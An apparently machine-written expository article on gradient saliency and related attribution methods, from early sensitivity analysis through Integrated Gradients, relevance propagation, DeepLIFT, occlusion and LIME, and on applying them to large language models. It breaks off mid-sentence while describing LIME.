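# Gradient saliency and the newer methods for explaining large language models

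## The models, the terms and the two groups of methods

A saliency method explains one output of a neural network by scoring the importance of each part of the input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores form a saliency map, which researchers usually draw as a heat map over the image. Most saliency methods compute their scores from a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers built these methods for classifiers of images and tabular data, and later applied them to language models, which generate text one piece at a time.

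Researchers have since developed methods for explaining large language models in particular. Some examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, and others produce explanations in ordinary words. Much of this newer work is called mechanistic interpretability. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for work that studies a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A saliency map over the input falls outside that definition, but the gradient calculation behind the map is harder to classify because researchers now run the same calculation on internal numbers.

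### Scores, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, its weights, which training sets. A classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

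The network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers the layers produce along the way are called the network's activations.

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of one class. The gradient of $f$ is the list of its rates of change with respect to each input, $\partial f/\partial x_1, \partial f/\partial x_2$ and so on. Each entry measures how sensitive the logit is to that input. For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs, with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ and $f = 4h$. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the activation $h$ is 3 and the logit is 12. Backpropagation starts from the output. The logit changes by 4 per unit change in $h$, and $h$ changes by 2 per unit change in $x_1$ and by $-1$ per unit change in $x_2$. Multiplying these rates gives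 the gradient $(8, -4)$, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.08.

In a deep network the backward pass works the same way, layer by layer, multiplying the sensitivities it has already computed by the slopes of the layer before. One pass gives the sensitivity of the chosen logit to every input and every activation in between. This takes far less computation than changing the inputs one at a time, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would require 150,528 runs of the network, one for each input number. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that gradient methods need one or a few forward and backward passes, whatever the number of inputs.

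The gradient accurately predicts how the output will change only when the change in the input is very small. If $x_1$ drops from 2 to 0 in the toy network, the gradient predicts that the logit will fall by 16, but it falls by 12 because ReLU's output cannot go below zero. Much of the later work on saliency methods addresses errors like this one.

### From a prompt to the next word

Most current language models are transformers. We can follow their computation on one short prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the same prompt, with "Fact:" in front, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt is useful because the answer depends on Dallas being in Texas, yet the word "Texas" appears in neither the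 prompt nor the answer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer ones are split into several. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* shows "Krusty" split into "Kr" and "usty", and gives the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-5 as about 200,000 tokens. Suppose the Dallas prompt makes eight tokens, one per word. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and adds or mixes in information about word order.

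From there each of the eight positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in these terms, and most later work on model internals follows them. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the two halves of a layer are

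$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position, so for the eight positions of the Dallas prompt, the stream would hold 32,768 numbers after each layer.

The attention half consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. The weights are positive and sum to one, and they depend on how well a "query" vector from the current position matches a "key" vector from each of these positions. The head then uses the weights to sum another vector from each position, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current position's stream. Elhage and colleagues describe this as moving information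 between tokens. For example, a head at "is" can bring in information the model computed at "Dallas".

The other half, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the width of the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

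After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model chooses the next token using only the probabilities at the final position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole prompt. The model appends the chosen token, such as "Austin", to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

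*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* observes that, at a single step, a language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens. This is why the older methods could be applied to language models. A researcher can choose the logit of "Austin" and backpropagate from it to the eight embeddings, just as one would backpropagate from the logit of "dog" to the pixels of a photograph. Language models add two complications. An embedding of 4,096 numbers yields 4,096 sensitivities, which a method must combine into one score per word, and an answer six tokens long involves six separate predictions.

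The additive design also gives something that image classifiers mostly lacked. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that the logit of a token splits into a sum. If $u$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "Austin", and $x_n$ is the embedding at the last position, then

$$f_{\text{Austin}} = x_n \cdot u + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output}) \cdot u + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} (\text{MLP output}) \cdot u.$$

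Layer normalisation complicates the sum, but for a given prompt it mostly scales every term by the same factor. The split measures the direct effect of each head and MLP layer on the logit. It leaves out the effect a head has through later layers, which can be most of its total effect in a model with dozens of layers.

### Inputs, internal parts and meanings

Methods for explaining a model often look alike but answer different questions. One question is which inputs mattered. For the Dallas prompt, the answer is a list of eight input scores, and most people would expect "Dallas" and "capital" to score high. "Texas" cannot get a score because it is not an input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns that input scores alone will not reveal the internal steps of multi-step reasoning.

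Another question is which internal parts (heads, MLP layers or neurons) mattered, and at which positions. The answer is again a set of scores. Assigning such scores, whether to inputs or to internal parts, is called attribution.

A separate question is what an activation represents, and the answer is a description. For example, someone might take the stream vector at "Dallas", halfway up the model, and ask whether it carries information about Texas. Ferrando and colleagues divide the field into methods that locate what was responsible for a prediction and methods that decode stored information. Neither kind of result implies the other. A head may have a large effect on "Austin" while nobody knows what it carries, and information may be easy to decode from an activation that no later layer uses. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues needed both kinds of evidence to argue that Claude 3.5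 Haiku goes through "Texas" to reach "Austin". Influence functions address a fourth question, about which training examples shaped an output.

The word "feature" has two meanings. In the older literature, and in Zhang and colleagues, it means an input variable, such as a pixel or a token. In work on language models, it usually means a property of the text that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Calling the first an input avoids confusion.

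### What is old and what is new

The methods fall into two broad groups, older ones that researchers carried over to language models and newer ones that they developed for these models. Some methods belong to both groups. The dates below are for early or defining work.

| Group | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | Gradient saliency maps | 2013 |
| | Perturbation methods: occlusion, LIME, SHAP | 2014, 2016, 2017 |
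| | Relevance propagation | 2015 |
| | Probes | 2015–2017 |
| Old calculations put to new use | Attribution patching | 2023 |
| | Attribution graphs | 2025 |
| | Jacobian lens | 2026 |
| New with language models | Sparse autoencoders applied to language models | 2023 |
| | Activation verbalisers | 2024 |
| | Self-explanation | 2020s |

Because of the middle group, the methods do not divide simply into old and new. Attribution patching uses the gradient of an output with respect to activations instead of pixels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, computing it by backpropagation and averaging the result over a thousand prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods for scoring inputs, internal parts and training data share three techniques (perturbations, gradients and linear approximations) and differ mainly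 in what they score. Their argument fits attribution well but applies less well to methods that decode what an activation means, and they list sparse autoencoders among the exceptions.

Some of the newest methods have roots in the 1990s. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to work on sparse coding by Olshausen and Field in 1996. They also see efforts in the early 1990s to extract simple state machines from recurrent networks as a precedent for today's searches for circuits, the small sub-networks behind particular behaviours. The change with language models was partly one of scale. By 2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from a single model.

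### Five questions to put to any method

Two methods can each print a number beside "Dallas" and mean quite different things by it. Five questions bring out the difference:

1. What unit does the method score?
2. What output does it explain?
3. What change does it consider?
4. What must be true for the score to mean importance?
5. What access to the model does it need?

A plain gradient and a deletion test both score the tokens of the Dallas prompt. Both can explain the logit of "Austin", but a researcher might prefer to explain the difference between the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento". The word "capital" helps the model name a capital city, so it could score high for "Austin" alone but low for the difference, because both cities are capitals.

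The two methods consider different changes to the input. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny shift in the embedding of "Dallas", to a point that corresponds to no word. The deletion test runs the model on "The capital of the state containing is", which is not a sentence. Treating the gradient as a measure of importance requires assuming that the slope at this point also describes larger changes, while treating the deletion result that way requires assuming that the model handles the broken sentence much as it handles the intact one. Either assumption can fail while the scores still look sensible, so researchers distinguish a faithful explanation, which describes what the model computes, from a plausible one, which looks right to people.

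*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score inputs, warns that most such methods, including every gradient-based one, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the scores are causal only under assumptions that users rarely state. The warning applies most strongly to tabular data about the world, where people may read a score for "income" as a finding about income itself. With a language model, the experimenter controls the prompt, so a deletion test does establish what the deletion did to the output, but it is unclear what that effect shows about the sentence as written.

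A researcher's access to a model often determines which methods they can use. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Deletion requires only output probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models may withhold even those. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* lists GPT-5 and Claude among the models that give no log probabilities, and notes that researchers can instead check whether the top token changes, though this gives much rougher scores. The number of calls to the model is another limit, since SHAP-style scores take at least a couple of hundred for a single output token. Methods that examine internals require access to the activations and usually the ability to alter them. For the most capable commercial models, that generally means working at the company that built them or having its permission.

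## Sensitivity: the gradient as a measure of importance

Gradient saliency grew out of sensitivity analysis, the study of how much a system's output changes when its inputs or settings change. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Schönhof, Werner and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of sensitivity analysis on learning machines to the 1960s, when researchers began to study how such changes led to misclassification. By the early 1990s engineers were computing the derivatives by backpropagation, mostly to find out which measurements a network did not need.

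### Pruning inputs in early networks

A network with fewer inputs trains faster and needs less data, so Zurada et al. (1994) wanted to drop irrelevant measurements from models of chip fabrication. In *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, they computed the sensitivity $\partial o_k/\partial x_i$ of each output $o_k$ to each input $x_i$. Sensitivity varies between training examples, so they combined the values over the training set as a root mean square, a mean absolute value or a maximum. All three discard the sign so that positive and negative sensitivities don't cancel. They also put the inputs on a common scale, because the size of a derivative depends on the units. For example, the derivative is a thousand times smaller for a voltage in millivolts than for the same voltage in volts. They then ranked the inputs by sensitivity and dropped those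 below the largest gap.

They tried this on 81 artificial examples with four inputs, only three of which affected the outputs. The sensitivities correctly identified the fourth as irrelevant, and a network without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. When they deleted an input that mattered, the network could not learn the data. The method did less well on a noisier problem with 20 inputs, where it ranked two inputs with a real but weak influence below some that had no relation to the outputs.

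Gradients were one of many ways to measure an input's importance. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000) compared sixteen ways to rank a network's inputs, judging each by how well new networks performed on the inputs it kept. The five sensitivity methods placed between joint fifth and joint tenth. The best method measured how much performance dropped when an input was held at a fixed value, but another method based on the same idea came last.

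The term "saliency map" also dates from this period, but with a different meaning. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995), Mørch, Kjems and colleagues defined the saliency of an input as the change in the network's training error when that input is removed. They trained a network on 64 brain scans of eight people to predict how fast each person's eyes were moving. Retraining it 34,863 times, leaving out one point in the scan each time, would have taken far too long, so they estimated the changes with a Taylor expansion. The largest salient cluster lay in the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same data. Their method gives one map per trained network, showing which points mattered across all the scans, so it cannot explain the prediction for a particular scan.

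### One prediction at a time

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, objected that rankings over a whole data set give only an "ensemble view". An input can matter a great deal for some cases and not at all for others. For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation of its prediction at a data point $x_0$ as the gradient of the probability $p$ of the positive class at that point:

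$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x=x_0}.$$

A positive entry means that a slight increase in that input makes the positive class more likely. Some classifiers, such as support vector machines, output no probability to differentiate, so the researchers fitted a smooth approximation of the classifier and differentiated that instead.

Their main test came from drug discovery. They trained a model to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures in each compound. They computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their mean gradient. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be harmful came near the top. The five known to counteract harmful ones had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

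Individual explanations revealed an exception for steroids that an average over all compounds would have hidden. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a molecule more likely to cause mutations, and the gradient was positive for most compounds containing one. For almost all the steroids containing one, it was slightly below zero, consistent with a 1983 report by chemists that steroids are immune to this effect. The agreement with known chemistry supports the model and the gradients jointly, since accurate gradients of a model that had learned the wrong chemistry would not have matched the chemists' findings.

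### The saliency map for images

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. They began with a model simple enough that the importance of each pixel seems obvious. If the score of class $c$ is a linear function of the image $I$, written out as one long list of numbers, then

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c,$$

and the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

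$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ now plays the part of the weights. It has three entries for each pixel of a colour image, one per colour channel. To get a single score for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R,G,B\}} |w_{ijk}|.$$

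If a pixel's gradients are 0.2 for red, −0.9 for green and 0.1 for blue, its score is 0.9. The map no longer shows that more green would lower the class score.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that dropping the gradient's sign by taking absolute values gave clearer maps of photographs. They suggested that the sign depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background, so that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in the data they used. They also capped the largest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of the map almost black. Much of a map's appearance depends on choices like these, which are unrelated to the network.

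Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps on the localisation task of a 2013 image recognition contest, in which a system must name an object and draw a box around it. They had trained their network only on image labels, not boxes. They took the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation program used these colours to outline the object, and they drew a box around the outline. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, lower than the 50.0% of their own fully supervised entry from the year before, but higher than the 29.9% of the winner, which had trained on boxes.

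This is good evidence that the large gradients tend to fall on the object. But the segmentation program helped locate the object, and locating the object is different from finding the pixels the network relied on. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail this test. Later researchers devised separate tests of whether gradient maps are faithful.

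### Four premises

Reading a gradient map as a map of importance requires four premises:

1. The input can vary continuously.
2. The model is nearly linear around the input.
3. A small change to the input is the relevant one.
4. A large slope means that an input is important.

Pixels come close enough to varying continuously, since brightness usually has 256 steps and a network will accept any value in between. The chemical data of Baehrens and colleagues are less continuous, because a molecule can have one epoxide or two but not 1.01. Their gradients still matched the chemistry, so a smooth model can give useful slopes for whole-number inputs, though whole numbers have an order and words don't.

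Near-linearity is harder to judge because a network built from ReLUs is exactly linear within a small region around almost any input, but its slopes jump at the region's edge. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the jump with a single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Between $x = 9.99$ and $x = 10.01$, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A large network has many such edges, and an image may be very close to some of them.

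### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over places that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might really depend on those pixels, in which case the map is accurate. Or the gradients might change so sharply with tiny changes to the image that their values at any one image mean little.

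To look for such fluctuations, they took a correctly classified image and moved it in a random direction, by so little that a person could not tell the first image from the last. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. If $M_c(x)$ is the gradient map for class $c$, the smoothed map is

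$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where each $\varepsilon_j$ is a fresh sample of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. Adding noise to the images during training also made the maps cleaner, and the two effects added up.

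All of these judgements were made by eye. Smilkov and colleagues looked through a random sample of 200 images and found their maps more coherent than plain gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They had no ground truth to compare with, so they could not show that these more plausible maps were also more faithful. They offered the fluctuating slopes only as a conjectured explanation, and noted that noise might sharpen the maps for other reasons, such as its different effects on different textures.

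SmoothGrad also explains a slightly different function, a blurred version of the network. Apart from sampling error, the average of the gradients over noisy copies of the input is the gradient of the average score over noisy copies. Whether the blurring is an improvement depends on whether the fine detail matters to the person asking. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed averaging the gradients in a small box around a data point, to cancel the influence of outliers in the training data. They pointed out that near an outlier the model is wrong and the gradient correctly reflects the model. Someone looking for faults in the model might therefore want to see the detail that averaging removes.

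### Saturation

The premise that a small change is the relevant one fails in a more basic way. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1),$$

which adds two inputs but never exceeds 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes it for inputs of zero or more, in the form $f = 1 - h$ with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. While the sum is below 1, backpropagation multiplies two slopes of −1, which gives a gradient of 1 for each input. Once the sum passes 1, the ReLU outputs zero and its slope is zero, so both gradients vanish.

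| Input | Output | Gradients | Fall in output if $x_1$ becomes 0 | Fall if both become 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

At (0.3, 0.3), the gradient correctly predicts the effect of every deletion. At (1, 1), it is zero for both inputs, although together they produce the whole output. This is called saturation: the output has reached a level where slightly increasing or decreasing either input doesn't change it. Deleting one input at a time also fails to show their importance at (1, 1), because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1. At (0.7, 0.7), deleting either input does change the output, even though the gradient is still zero.

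The zeros are correct as sensitivities. They become misleading only when someone reads them as importance.

Early researchers ran into the same problem. *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994) describes a study by Klimasauskas of a simple classifier whose derivatives differed clearly from zero only along the borders between classes. Baehrens and colleagues consider three clusters in a horizontal row, where the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero even though horizontal position determines the class. They suggest using second derivatives, which can show that the horizontal direction matters but cannot favour left or right, since moving either way changes the class. If the probability is completely flat around the point, second derivatives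 are also zero, and they concede that the approach then gives no meaningful explanation. Approximating the classifier with a smoother model can restore a usable gradient, but the smoother model follows the original less closely.

Flat regions also occur in large, accurate networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found them in GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They recorded the probability of the top class as they gradually raised the brightness of 30 random photographs from black to normal. The curve flattened for all 30 images, and for most of them it was flat by about 20% of normal brightness. The raw class scores and the activations in the middle layers flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause. The researchers suspect that the gradients of important inputs shrink once the network has learned to use them well, which would make saturation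 a normal result of successful training.

One of their photographs shows the effect on a heat map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The average gradient was nearly zero at full brightness. It was much larger when the image was dim, and the large gradients then fell on the camera. A heat map scaled to its own maximum hides this difference in size because it shows only how large the gradients are relative to each other. Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole path from black to the full image.

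SmoothGrad is a poor remedy for saturation because it helps near the edge of a flat region but does almost nothing deep inside one. With noise of standard deviation 0.15 on each input of $f$, a copy of the point (1, 1) has roughly a one in a million chance of landing where the sum is below 1, so the averaged gradient stays practically zero. At (0.55, 0.55), just past the edge, about 32% of the copies land on the slope, so the averaged gradient is 0.32.

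### Does a large slope mean importance?

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) states the remaining premise as an explicit assumption: inputs with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than inputs with smaller ones. One difficulty is that the gradient depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Baehrens and colleagues used the probability, and Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. The two are related by

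$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right),$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. When the network is nearly certain of class $c$, the sum is almost equal to the first term in the bracket, and the gradient of the probability shrinks towards zero even if the logit is still rising steeply. Simonyan and colleagues had a different reason for preferring logits. When they used gradients to generate a typical image of a class, they found that one can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that the two choices can lead to radically different maps.

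*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that logits also have a weakness, because their gradients can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a classifier has two logits, $3x$ and $x$. Subtracting $3x$ from both gives $0$ and $-2x$. The predictions are the same, but the gradient of the first logit has gone from 3 to 0. A suitable choice of added function could produce almost any gradient map for a logit without changing any prediction. The gradient of the difference between two logits is unaffected, and in the example it is 2 both before and after the subtraction.

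In practice, the logit maps of ordinary networks do look structured. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that this is because the logits of a trained classifier also encode a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this hidden model. They tested this on a standard set of small images by adding a training term that pulled the hidden model closer to the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the hidden model away from the data made the maps worse. If the hypothesis is right, a sharp outline of a dog in a gradient map may show much more about what the network has learned about how dogs look than about how it tells dogs from wolves.

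Even with a well-chosen output, a gradient shows only how changes to the input would change that output. When Baehrens and colleagues computed explanations for handwritten digits, the explanations for a "2" often marked blank paper where extra strokes would turn it into an "8". Schönhof and colleagues make the general point that such a map marks the pixels that would make an object more or less like its class, but does not explain why the object belongs to the class now.

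An input's slope and its contribution to the score can differ even in the linear model that Simonyan and colleagues started from. An input with a weight of 8 has a slope of 8 whatever its value, but it adds its weight times its value to the score, so it adds nothing when its value is zero.

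## Contribution: dividing the output among the inputs

A method called gradient times input extends the linear model's weight times value to deep networks, with the gradient in place of the weight. It scores input $i$ as

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the toy network $f = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient at (2, 1) is (8, −4). Multiplying each component by its input gives scores of 16 and −4, which add up to the logit, 12. Unlike the gradient, these scores divide the output among the inputs, so they measure how much each input contributed.

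The scores sum exactly to the output because this network has no constant terms. Shrikumar and colleagues show how a constant can distort the scores, again using the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.01$, gradient times input assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the constant, although the output is only 0.01. Saturation also causes errors. The function $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ has zero gradients at (1, 1), so both inputs score zero even though the output is 1.

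### Baselines and completeness

People usually assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply the same reasoning to neural networks. They choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The quantity to explain is then the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. A method has the property of completeness if its contributions $\phi_i$ add up to that difference:

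$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A contribution of 0.5 is 0.5 units of output, whereas a pixel's brightness on a saliency map isn't measured in units of output.

The saturating function rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), so the contributions of the two inputs should add up to 1. Gradient times input, which implicitly uses the same baseline, gives a total of 0.

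### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path travelled. For the saturating function, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, where the inputs sum to 1, and 0 after that. Each integral is therefore 0.5, and each input gets a contribution of 0.5.

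Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's gradient times the total distance that input travels. Adding up these rates along the path gives the total change in the output, and Integrated Gradients keeps a separate running total for each input.

In practice, a program computes the gradient at a limited number of evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add points if it is too far from that value. With 20 points, the contributions for the saturating function add up to 0.9 because the sampling misses part of the slope.

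They also used the method to find faults in networks. In one that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, several atoms had identical contributions although their neighbours differed. This led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. This is stronger evidence for the method than a tidy heat map, because they could confirm the flaw without relying on the contributions.

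### Passing credit back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the output without computing a gradient. They call the output's value its relevance. Working backwards, they distribute each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, so that the total is the same at every layer:

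$$f(x) = \cdots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

One rule that does this gives each neuron a share in proportion to the signal it sent forward. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the weight $w_{ik}$ connects it to neuron $k$, then

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}}\,R_k^{(l+1)}.$$

The neuron $h$ in the toy network has a relevance of 12. It received 4 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, a total of 3, so $x_1$ gets $12 \times 4/3 = 16$ and $x_2$ gets −4. These are the same scores as before. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if we ignore the small terms that prevent division by zero.

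The rule has the same difficulty with saturation. In the network $f = 1 - h$ with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the neuron $h$ is zero at (1, 1), so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and the inputs receive none. Splitting each constant equally among a layer's inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in one of their linear examples, would give each input 0.5. Conservation alone does not determine which method to choose. Bach and colleagues stress that they define relevance propagation by its constraints, which different algorithms can satisfy with different results. Later versions for transformers add further rules.

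DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation by replacing slopes with ratios of larger changes. It runs the network on the baseline and the input and compares the activations. In the saturating network, the sum going into the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 0.5, although the slope at (1, 1) is zero. A single backward pass carries this ratio back through the weights and gives each input a contribution of 0.5.

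The price is that two networks computing exactly the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues consider DeepLIFT's difference a defect, since training might produce either version by chance. The difference matters less to someone who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output.

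Shrikumar and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits by erasing the pixels that each method scored as most characteristic of an 8 rather than a 3 or a 6. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately was best at turning one digit into another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is rare on these simple images.

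*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method for convolutional image networks, whose layers produce grids of activations called maps. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each map $A_k$ in the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get a weight $\omega_k$. The heat map is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Big).$$

The result highlights the regions that favour the chosen class. Its resolution is that of the last convolutional layer, which is much lower than the image's, and its scores do not add up to the output.

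### Removing inputs

A more direct way to find out what an input contributes is to remove it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a method called occlusion, in which they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label changed to "tennis ball". They concluded that the network was responding to the object and not just its surroundings, although they illustrated this with only three images.

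Occlusion needs no gradients and measures a real change in the output. But like the gradient, it gives both inputs of the saturating function a score of 0 at (1, 1), because either input alone is enough to produce the same output.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many combinations of inputs and fits a simple model to the results. For a text, it deletes random sets of words. For an image, it greys out random patches. If $z_i$ is 1 when input $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the simple model is

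$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

and LIME chooses the scores $\phi_i$ that minimise the weighted squared error

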